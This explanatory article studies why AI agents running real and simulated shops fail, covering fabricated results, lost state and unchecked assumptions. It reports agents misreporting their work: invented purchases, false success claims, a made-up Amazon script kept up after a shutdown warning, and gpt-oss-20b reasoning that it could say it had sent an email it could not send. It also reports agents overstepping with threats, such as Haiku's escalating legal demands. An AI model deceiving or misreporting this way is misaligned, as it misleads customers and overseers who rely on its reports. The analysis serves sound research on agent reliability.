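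Other incidents suggest that Luna loses track of its own decisions. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and The Star describes Luna's founders as less impressed with its memory than with its employee handbook. In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. These cases make forgetfulness a plausible cause of the closed days, but they don't establish it. Backlund had told Observer that the company would try new models as they came out, so the agent may have been running on a different model by August.

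Luna's public statements do little to explain the closure. In *On Running a Real Business*, written thirteen days after the opening, Luna listed staff schedules among the decisions it mostly made without human input. It wrote that revenue was growing and did not mention the closure. When asked for an example of a mistake in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna named its habit of reordering bottled water and its voice agent's promises to call customers back, which it could not do.

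Luna may still have known about the closed days. The post was a reply to sceptics and the interview was publicity, so Luna had reason to present the shop well in both. Pena's report, with Backlund's remark about the apology, appeared about a day before the post. If he described the messages correctly, Luna had known about the closure and either left it out or no longer had that information available.

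## Orders, payments and tools that did not exist

Luna's public statements left out the days when its shop was closed. Agents in real shops have also reported things that never happened, such as a purchase nobody had made or a conversation with an employee who did not exist. Such a report is a fabricated result if nothing in the agent's log matches it. The best-documented cases come from real shops, where customers and staff could compare what the agent said with what they knew.

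### Claudius and its invented colleague

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes on things such as the shop's cash flow, because the full history would not have fit in its context window. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

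Some of Claudius's false beliefs came from the set-up and were not fabrications. Its email tool couldn't send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius. The experimenters had also told Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack.

Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account that it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say how long this lasted, whether any payments went astray, or whether Claudius had ever had the right details. If it had, and they had dropped out of its context window, that would explain why it couldn't give the right account, but not why it made one up.

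On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

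The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or make a delivery. Claudius then became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The blazer is the most famous of these claims, but the conversation with Sarah matters more for the state of the business. An agent that believes it has agreed restocking plans with a colleague has reason to expect full shelves, but in this case nobody had agreed to fill them. Anthropic does not report any order or promise to a customer resulting from the conversation, and says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode.

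### Purchases that nobody had made

Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried out Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy essentials for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

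This mistake is more dangerous than believing that a delivery has arrived when it is still on its way. That delivery will come if the agent waits, but nobody was sending the items in Vendo's notes. The late rush of orders suggests that Vendo noticed the mistake or that someone pointed it out. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how Vendo learned of it, and he prints none of the notes. Vendo may have tried to buy the items and failed, or it may have recorded a planned purchase as a completed one. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson attributed the problem to the number of requests arriving at once.

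Luna's claims about tea are harder to assess. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a specific vendor, although the shop sold no tea. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, drawing on NBC News, reports that Luna told a journalist the shop sold tea. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary.

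A real tea order would have left an email or a card payment in Luna's log. The published evidence against the order is less direct. The shop did not have tea on its shelves, so it had little reason to order any. In its interview with Sherwood News, Luna named tea first among the products it stocked, so either the shop had started selling tea by then or Luna was making the same mistake again.

Luna's phone calls also run on a different model from its written work. PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini Flash-Lite handles the calls because it is faster and cheaper, though more prone to confusion. If the voice model had no access to the order list, it could respond to a caller's question about an order only by guessing or by replying that it had no information.

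### Reading an invention back

A false note can mislead an agent every time the agent reads it. Suppose an agent in Vendo's position writes "sunscreen: procured" on Monday without buying any. The memory tool reports success because it saved the text. By Wednesday, Monday's messages have dropped out of the context window. When someone asks about the sunscreen, the agent checks its notes and gets "sunscreen: procured" back as a tool result.

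Unless the note includes a source, such as an order number, it doesn't show whether the purchase happened. When the agent now says the sunscreen is on its way, it is repeating what it made up on Monday.

After realising that it was 1 April, Claudius wrote a note of this kind about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to Claudius, the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees and then returned to normal work. Anthropic does not know how Claudius recovered. The false note may have helped by giving it a reason to stop claiming to be human.

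*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents the same loop with whole files. In its most severe cases, an agent wrote an entire medical record or policy report, saved it under the filename the user had requested, and then used it as if it were a download. A user who checked that the file existed and that the agent's analysis matched it would have found nothing wrong.

The loop occurs only if the agent reads its notes, and some agents don't. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary on its scratchpad every day, but Backlund and Petersson observed that it never retrieved any of them. A false entry could still influence the model while it remained in the context window, but it could not reappear weeks later as a tool result.

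### Tool calls that were only text

In its worst-scoring Vending-Bench run, o3-mini described an action that it never took. At message 758 it wrote that it would now advance the simulation to the next day, and it named the right tool. But it wrote this as an ordinary sentence, and the software only runs a tool when the request is in a set format, so no day passed. The software sent its usual instruction to continue, and o3-mini replied that it was advancing to the next day now. Two messages later it wrote the same sentence again.

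Backlund and Petersson report that o3-mini was unable to call tools for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. In the excerpt, the model's replies alternate with the software's instruction, so o3-mini probably wrote about 650 of those messages. Because the clock had stopped, no more fees fell due, and net worth stayed at $369.05 from the last working tool call to the end of the run.

"I'll now advance the simulation" states an intention, but "Advancing" presents the action as under way, and the log contains no such action. The agent's mistake is partly excusable because the instruction to continue didn't mention a failed call. But agents in Vending-Bench also receive a notice of previous sales when a new day starts, and o3-mini received none. It does not remark on this in the published excerpt.

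The software around the model can turn the same slip into an invented result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The test software ended an episode as soon as a reply contained a final answer. If the same reply also contained a tool call, the software never ran it, so any temperature or appointment in the answer came from the model alone.

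In 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results although no tool had run. Gurram treats these figures as lower bounds and attributes the problem largely to the way the software accepted answers. The agents were mostly older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Such answers can also convince people. Three annotators judged 100 of the traces against a short description of each task, without seeing the correct tool output. In eight cases, at least two of them accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool.

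### Fabrication, forgetting and deception

A reader can identify a fabrication by comparing the agent's report with its log. Showing that the agent forgot something requires evidence that it once had the correct information and later failed to use it. Showing that it deceived someone requires evidence that it told them one thing while treating another as true. That evidence might come from a private note, the agent's reasoning or its next action.

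An agent can deceive or forget without inventing a tool result. Grok 4.7 could deceive by following its written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna needed a reminder of its own attendance rules before it dismissed an employee. Luna did not make up a rule in place of the ones it had forgotten.

Many cases are less clear, because deception "can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness", as Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says. Its vending agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders. When challenged, they usually apologised and corrected themselves, and Andon Labs considers most of these errors unintentional. It suggests that the correct information may no longer have been in the context window, or that the agent may not have used a tool to check its claim.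 The report does not say how often either happened.

An Andon Labs employee called Axel asked a GPT-5 agent how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled a cart and stopped before the final click. No such script existed. When Axel asked whether it was lying, the agent wrote "No deception intended" and said the script ran on a separate server, so it didn't appear in the list of tools. It then named the script `amz_cart_stager` and listed its inputs and outputs.

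Axel warned that Andon Labs might replace the model or shut the system down. The agent said it would stop preparing carts and share product links instead, but it never admitted that there had been no carts. A person still had to place each order, which limited the damage.

Forgetting explains little here, because GPT-5 had never had the tool. Whether the agent was deceiving Axel is less clear. Its explanation for the missing list entry looks like a cover story, but a language model that has already described a script may keep adding details consistent with that description. Andon Labs published no reasoning from this exchange that could settle the question.

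It did publish the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. When asked who made sure prices were fair, the agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles. Andon Labs' Lukas then asked for the team members' names. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and needed "to not fabricate real names". It then made up four, starting with Alex Martinez as pricing lead, and gave them to Lukas as the team's members.

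In a second, more damning exchange, Lukas asked the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the model noted that it didn't have the file and considered asking where to find it. It also considered claiming to have emailed the report: "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." It replied to Lukas with a made-up link and a made-up summary reporting no fire hazards, and said it had sent him the PDF.

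This is the strongest evidence against simple forgetting. Just before the model claimed to have sent an email, its reasoning included the fact that it could not send one. Because of that contradiction, the claim counts as deceiving Lukas under the operational test. However, the reasoning is muddled, and at one point it treats a "placeholder summary" as acceptable. It reads more like an attempt to satisfy a persistent customer than a plan to cause harm. Andon Labs saw the same motive in practically all the deception it found, where agents invented something to please a customer.

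*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* found similar contradictions in its agents' logs. One log contained entries such as "Dose found: None", yet the agent then confidently gave an answer that no source could support. Neither piece of evidence shows much about Claudius, Vendo or Luna, whose reasoning about the invented account, purchases and tea is not public.

### How often agents invent results

Andon Labs monitors its shops partly with other language models, which see only short stretches of an agent's messages and often can't tell whether a statement is true. Its examples therefore can't show how often agents make false statements. Researchers can measure this in controlled tests because they know what each tool returned.

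Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They made selected tool calls fail in one of nine ways and compared the final answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

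The type of failure affected how often agents gave false answers more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data but appeared to have worked, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. When a permission error stopped them from reading a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs, and most runs ended with an honest report of failure. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 after a tool returned only half the rows. The correct total was $48,750.

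The agent in that example added up real rows and assumed they were the complete set. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but under the definitions used here it is an unverified assumption if the agent could have counted the rows. The 17.3% therefore probably overstates how often these agents made up a tool result.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a product's stock level, and made every tool return something unusable. The main analysis covers 688 questions put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 14.1% of its answers, the model gave a value that the tool result couldn't support or made up a reason for refusing. This happened in 45.3% of cases where the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, and never when the tool reported an error.

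The fabrication count here also includes cases where the model invented nothing but repeated a corrupted value as the answer. The judge was a larger model from the same family, and the researchers checked its judgments against a person's on only 30 answers. The effect went in the same direction in three other models, which were tested under fewer conditions.

False claims of completed work are closer to Vendo's notes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation, by agents from eight model families. The simulator's database showed that the agent had failed the task in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those, the agent still claimed success in its last message, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through.

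False claims occurred in 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. All but 15 of them came from airline and retail tasks, where about one run in ten had one. Telecom tasks had very few, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state independently, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't establish the cause.

Advani's labels depend on whether the task failed and whether the agent's last message was worded confidently. An agent that issued the refund but got another part of the task wrong could therefore receive the same label as one that never issued it. People who checked 200 failures agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of cases, so this probably doesn't change the overall findings.

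The rates below can't be ranked against each other, because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counted as a false report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gurram | Tool results reported although no tool had run | 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the agent |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact after a tool fault | 5.5% (DeepSeek-V4) to 25.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) of runs |
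| Sethi and colleagues | Unsupported value, or false reason for refusing | 14.1% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Advani | Success claimed after a failed customer-service task | 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of failed runs |

More reasoning does not reliably prevent false reports. Kaynar and colleagues found that false reports were 8.3 percentage points more common when agents could not reason step by step. But the worst model in Advani's comparison had been trained to reason, and its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the other models released since the summer of 2026, so those models' rates may be different.

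### Whether invention explains the phantom deliveries

In Vending-Bench, the agents' false beliefs about deliveries began with a real email that gave an expected delivery date. The agents wrongly concluded from it that the orders had arrived, but they did not invent a message or a tool result.

The published excerpts contain no invented confirmation of a delivery. They omit the mistaken restocking orders, so some runs may have included one, but Backlund and Petersson's account of the usual failure doesn't require it.

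The controlled tests suggest the same. An email with an expected delivery date resembles the partial data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, because it is genuine and plausible but doesn't show whether the delivery arrived. The sub-agent's report of missing items is more like an explicit error message, which agents usually report honestly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that its machine had not been stocked. It greatly exaggerated the cause, but in the published excerpts it never claimed that the restocking had succeeded.

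Sonnet's inventions appear later in the run. At message 391 it stated that it had surrendered all its assets to the FBI, although its money was still in the account. At message 411 it wrote an imitation crime database entry that recorded a blocked attempt to access the business, although no tool had reported such an attempt. By then the agent had believed for at least 80 messages that the business was closed, so these inventions can't explain why it had earlier tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived.

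## Did the agent lose track of the state?

The agents may have lost track of their deliveries rather than invented them. A shop's state changes with every sale, order, delivery and payment, and an agent that doesn't look it up again has to keep track of each change itself. Suppose storage holds 24 cans on Monday. The sub-agent moves 8 of them to the machine that day and 5 on Tuesday, and another 24 arrive on Wednesday, so storage then holds 35. If the agent overlooks Tuesday's restock, it will count 40, and every later figure will be 5 too high until it checks the inventory.

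Small slips add up over a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the arithmetic for a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself. The number of steps it can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. If 1,000 messages in a Vending-Bench run changed the state of the shop, an agent with 99.9% accuracy would have only a 37% chance of finishing with correct beliefs about that state.

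This argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent never corrects itself. One inventory query would replace the agent's mistaken figure of 40 with the true figure of 35, so an agent that checks often enough can lose track many times without lasting harm.

### Three ways to lose a fact

*PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes the information in the active context window from the information the agent could still reach. Suppose an inventory query on Monday returns no cola, no cola arrives during the week, and on Friday the agent tries to restock cola.

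Monday's result may have dropped out of the model's context window by Friday. It may also have still been in the window, but the model failed to use it. Or the agent may have copied the result to its scratchpad on Monday and never opened the scratchpad again.

A larger context window would keep Monday's result available for longer, but the additional text around the result could make it easier to overlook, and notes help only if the agent reads them.

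### When the window filled and when sales stopped

Backlund and Petersson looked for a link between memory and failure in Vending-Bench. For each model, they compared the average number of simulated days before the agent stopped selling with the average number before its 30,000-token context window filled.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until window was full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
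| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two columns of days is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input can't be the only reason for the decline. They add that these models accept inputs of 100,000 to 2 million tokens but received only 30,000, and that Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window stopped growing.

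The abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. The table can't support that, because it tests only whether models struggle as their input gets longer. If they did, trouble should start while the context window is filling. Facts dropping out of the window can cause trouble only once it is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, which one would expect if lost facts were to blame, but also if the agents eventually failed for some unrelated reason.

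On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before, so both typically failed with their whole history still in context.

The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took almost twice as long as any other model to fill its window. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the table is 0.81 for the other eight models. There is some reason to leave it out, because its row probably comes from a single run, although Backlund and Petersson say they ran every model five times. Its mean and lowest net worth are both $273.70, and its mean and lowest unit sales are both 118. Five runs would hardly give identical results. Removing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well gives 0.84, so the 0.81 doesn't depend on that model's unusually early dates.

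Neither correlation, 0.167 or 0.81, settles the question. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.75 for the first, which uses nine models, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the second, which uses eight. Each point is also an average of runs that can differ widely. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, so its average of 15 days comes mostly from the fifth.

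A high correlation could arise even if no agent ever forgot an order, because differences in pace could raise or lower both columns together. An agent that makes many tool calls per simulated day fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, which leaves it less time to sell anything. Gemini 1.5 Flash used about 3,300 tokens a day while its window was filling, compared with about 590 for Sonnet.

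### Windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens

A better test keeps the model the same and changes the size of the context window. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, five times with each of three window sizes. The agents with larger windows did worse on average.

In the standard runs, GPT-4o mini took 57 days to fill its 30,000-token context window and stopped selling after 71 days. At the same pace, it would have filled a 10,000-token window in about 19 days and a 60,000-token window in about 114. An agent with the largest window would therefore often still have had its full history in context when sales stopped. If losing facts from the context window were the main cause of failure, that agent should have done best.

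The 10,000-token agents did not make up for their smaller window by taking more notes. Backlund and Petersson found no significant difference in how often the three groups used the memory tools.

The comparison covers only one weak model, GPT-4o mini, and its results were very uneven. In the standard setting, two of its five runs ended with a gain, and most of the others failed early. Backlund and Petersson don't report whether the gap in scores is larger than chance would produce. The comparison is fair evidence that a larger window did not help GPT-4o mini, but much weaker evidence that it made the model's results worse.

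### Sonnet's unread notes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never read back its daily summaries of sales and stock, yet it outscored every other model on average.

One reason may be that the agent didn't need the notes. In its best run, it checked its money balance every day and used its sub-agent to find out what was in the machine, so it got current figures directly from the business. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may itself have helped Sonnet reason over longer periods, much as models do better on hard problems when they work through them in words. At Sonnet's average pace, each summary would have stayed in the context window for several weeks.

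Unread notes probably do more harm when they hold facts that the agent can't easily look up. The person who tried the simulation used the scratchpad for supplier email addresses and account numbers, which the inventory and balance tools don't return. If an agent loses an account number and never opens the note that contains it, its next order may fail, whereas it can recover a lost stock figure with one query.

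### Fresh counts and running tallies

A test without a shop can measure more directly how well a model keeps track of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model reads up to 64,000 updates to between 2 and 16 variables and has to give their final values. The same updates can appear as computer code, spreadsheet entries or descriptions of people moving between rooms.

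StateBench has four difficulty levels, based on the kind of update. The shop examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

| Update | Rule | Shop example | Newest models on long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value never changes | x ← 4 | A supplier's account number | Strong |
| New value replaces the old | x ← 4, later x ← 2 | An inventory query returns 24 cans | Strong |
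| Value changes by an amount | x ← (x + δ) mod N | Adding each delivery and subtracting each restock | At chance |
| Two values change places | x ↔ y | Two products swap slots in the machine | At chance |

The newest models were Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (unrelated to the shop agent Luna). On the two harder levels, they did no better than chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Vending-Bench's 30,000-token window lies within that range. The models had every update in the window but failed to use the information correctly.

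The researchers also measured the share of steps at which changing a variable would change the final answer. When updates replace old values, the median is only 8%, because a later update usually overwrites the change. When updates add or subtract an amount, the median is 76%, so an error at most steps would make the total wrong.

An agent that has just read "24 cans in storage" can safely forget every earlier stock figure. If it instead works out its stock from weeks of deliveries and restocks, it has to remember every one. An agent can also query its cash balance and discard the old figure, but if it subtracts each fee and purchase from last month's balance, it has to get every subtraction right.

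StateBench is harsher than a shop in some ways. Its totals wrap round to zero when they reach N, unlike stock, and it gives no credit for a near miss. An agent that believes it has 36 cans when it has 35 would fail the test but hardly suffer in business, whereas believing it has 36 when it has none would hurt the business.

Language models did better in other tests. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of changes in three tasks, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Models of the previous generation understood the tasks and started well, but often failed after a certain number of steps.

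*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models update the contents of a box when someone puts an object in or takes one out, which is similar to tracking the stock in a storage room. Earlier tests of this kind found that models had a limited ability to do this, and that training on computer code improved it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that large enough models are now more accurate than people at following objects through a story, although both do worse as the situation gets more complicated. A recent model that reads that 24 cans arrived and that the sub-agent then put all 24 in the machine should therefore have little trouble working out that storage is empty.

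### A long run of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long series of easy steps. They gave the models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on, although the simple formula for compounding errors assumes it stays constant.

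To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with mixtures of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which makes another error likely when the text is full of errors.

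Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. They were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn, which Sinha and colleagues measured as the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
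| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 or fewer |

GPT-5 had to keep only one total, while StateBench mixes two kinds of update across as many as 16 variables. This difference may explain why GPT-5's result seems to clash with the StateBench scores of newer models, which fell to chance on lists that may have held only several hundred updates. Tracking a vending machine with 12 slots is more like StateBench than like keeping one total.

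Some Vending-Bench runs look like self-conditioning on a larger scale. Sonnet's refusals became more extreme as they piled up in its context window, and o3-mini kept repeating its sentence about advancing to the next day. Sinha and colleagues found that training models to reason protected them from self-conditioning in an adding task, but o3-mini had also been trained to reason, so that protection may not carry over to an agent with tools.

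They also found that a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did better when its context held only its most recent turns, because its old mistakes were no longer included. This could partly explain why GPT-4o mini did better with smaller windows in Vending-Bench. Keeping only recent turns suits a running total, where the model needs only the last correct figure. In a shop, it could remove the record of an order placed three weeks ago that has still not arrived.

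### Many requests at once

Andon Labs, which runs agents in real shops, blamed lost context for some of its vending agents' false order statuses. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that a limited context window was probably also why the agent running the company's Stockholm café made mistakes with its orders. In *The barista is human*, Brooks quotes her as saying that once old orders drop out of the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

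This problem would not be confined to the models of 2024 and 2025. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a 2026 talk that Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café for its first few months before GPT-5.5 replaced it. Andon Labs can read the café's logs, so its diagnosis deserves some weight, but a trace of the agent repeating an order soon after the first one dropped out of the context window would be much stronger evidence.

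Lukas Petersson blamed parallel requests for Vendo's false notes. He told Lichtenberg that the agent does very well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

Parallel requests could cause an agent to lose information by filling the context window faster. In a window the size of Vending-Bench's, 40 requests of 500 tokens each would fill two-thirds of the space in a day, whereas Sonnet at its usual pace would have needed more than a month. Parallel requests could also cause losses by giving the model more orders to keep apart while all of them are still in the window.

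*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that, in StateBench tests of smaller, openly available models, accuracy depended mainly on the kind of update, the length of the list and the size of the model. The number of variables was not a main influence. This suggests that the amount of text matters more than the number of orders, although Vendo had more requests to follow than the 16 variables StateBench allows.

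Even so, a full context window does not fully explain Vendo's notes. An agent that had lost track of an order would probably have no record of it or place it twice, but Vendo had a record of a purchase that never happened.

### Late deliveries and missing money

Losing track of the state does not explain well why agents in Vending-Bench believed that orders had arrived when they had not. An agent can lose track of a delivery only if it first knew where the goods were, and these agents had only an expected delivery date.

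In its shortest run, Sonnet probably still had the email with that date in its context window. The run's 18 or so simulated days probably fell within the 391 messages up to its first refusal, or about 22 messages a day. If three days passed between the order and the expected date, that would be about 65 messages, which fit into 30,000 tokens unless they average more than 460 tokens each.

Sonnet's mistaken rule about 10 days without sales is more likely to be a tracking failure, because Sonnet had probably received the correct rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro's belief that it was nearly out of money is also a more likely case. It may have been subtracting fees and purchases from an old balance, a kind of running tally that much newer models get wrong in StateBench, but it may equally have guessed.

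## Did the agent assume what it could have checked?

An agent that knows only an expected delivery date can't have lost track of an actual delivery, but it may have assumed that the goods had arrived when it could have checked. This explanation fits Backlund and Petersson's diagnosis of the Vending-Bench failures. It also fits the reverse mistake, in which an agent checks storage too early and keeps believing that its goods never came.

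### From an expected date to a delivered order

For the restocking error to count as an unverified assumption, four things have to be true:

1. The agent knew only when the supplier expected the goods to arrive.
2. When that date came, the agent treated the goods as delivered.
3. It had a way to check.
4. It ordered the restock without checking.

The agent had the supplier's email with the expected delivery date. Backlund and Petersson call this a "delivery confirmation email", which could also mean confirmation that the goods have arrived. They don't reproduce any of these emails, but if the wording was as ambiguous as the name, the agent may have misread an unclear email rather than guessed.

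They also report that the agent assumes the order has arrived as soon as the date comes. This is their interpretation of the traces, and an agent might instead order a restock to check whether the goods are there. The reactions to failed restocks make that unlikely, because an agent that was only checking would have had little reason to treat the failure as an emergency.

The main agent could have checked, because it can query the storage inventory itself. The lack of an arrival email was also a sign that the delivery had not arrived.

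The fourth point is the least certain because Backlund and Petersson don't say whether the agents queried the inventory before ordering the restock. An agent that had just seen an empty storage room and ordered the restock anyway would have made a state-tracking error. They describe an assumption based on the date, so a missing check is more likely, but only the full traces could confirm it. Andon Labs suspected a similar omission when agents in its real shops gave customers false order statuses.

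*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate work and wait for the results, tests for this confusion. In one scenario, an intermediate product arrives before the full result, and the main agent has to distinguish provisional information from evidence that the work is complete. An expected delivery date is also provisional information.

When the sub-agent reported missing items, the agents made another assumption, that something had gone seriously wrong. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs trace reviewers to look for this pattern, in which an agent responds to a failed tool with an assumption, doesn't acknowledge that it lacks real data, and then treats the assumption as a verified fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when it told an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure that no tool had reported.

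### Haiku's single look at the storage room

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, ordered goods and checked the storage inventory once, before the goods arrived. It did not check again after they came, and concluded that the supplier had charged the agent's account and sent nothing.

The agent emailed the supplier every day. At first it gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but the notice periods shrank until an email gave the supplier one second to pay. That email demanded a refund of $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 daily fees of $2, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of the business. In a later message, the agent counted 124 days and claimed $54,520.50 in damages.

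Meanwhile, the agent was running out of money. Paying $272.50 from the opening $500 would have left $227.50, enough for 113 daily fees. If it sold nothing, the business would have ended after ten unpaid fees, around day 123, which is close to the agent's count. For most of that time, it could have sold the $272.50 worth of goods it had in storage.

The inventory result was correct when Haiku received it, but it only showed that the goods had not arrived yet. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) separate facts that change through an agent's own actions from facts that can change without the agent acting, such as where an object is. An agent can often work out the first kind from its own history. A delivery is the second kind, so Haiku could not tell from its history of tool calls and angry emails that the goods had arrived. Song and Cai argue that more reasoning can't correct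 such a belief, because the missing information has to come from the environment.

Haiku may also have ignored information it already had. The simulator should have sent Haiku an email when the goods reached storage. If Haiku read that email and kept demanding a refund, it made a state-tracking error. If it never opened the email, it acted on an assumption that one query could have corrected. The published excerpts don't show which happened.

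Backlund and Petersson found that the weaker models often failed to understand that they had received their goods, while the stronger models typically treated goods in transit as delivered. In both cases, an inventory query at the right time would have shown whether the goods had arrived.

### Poor sales blamed on the location

In its second-shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked for a new site, but the real problem was that it hadn't understood how to stock the machine. The sales figures were accurate, but several causes could explain them, including high prices and empty slots. The agent could have asked its sub-agent to list what was in the machine. In the simulator Backlund and Petersson describe, daily sales depend on prices, product variety, the weather, the time of year, the day of the week and random noise, and can't exceed the stock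 in the machine. Location isn't a factor, so a better site would not have raised sales.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that agents should look for evidence against an action before they take it, because a wrong action can pass any number of checks that look only for support. Searching for busier locations would probably have turned up some, and the agent could have taken them as support for its plan. Listing the machine's contents would have tested the plan, since empty slots would have counted against the move. Similarly, rereading Monday's email on Thursday morning would only confirm the expected date, while an inventory query could show that the carton had not arrived.

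### Was the simulator to blame?

One could reasonably blame the simulator's design for the agent's error. People often act on promised dates. A shopkeeper who expects a delivery on Thursday may well ask an assistant to fill the shelves that morning. In Vending-Bench, goods can arrive after the agent has started work for the day, and an agent that follows this practice then gets an error.

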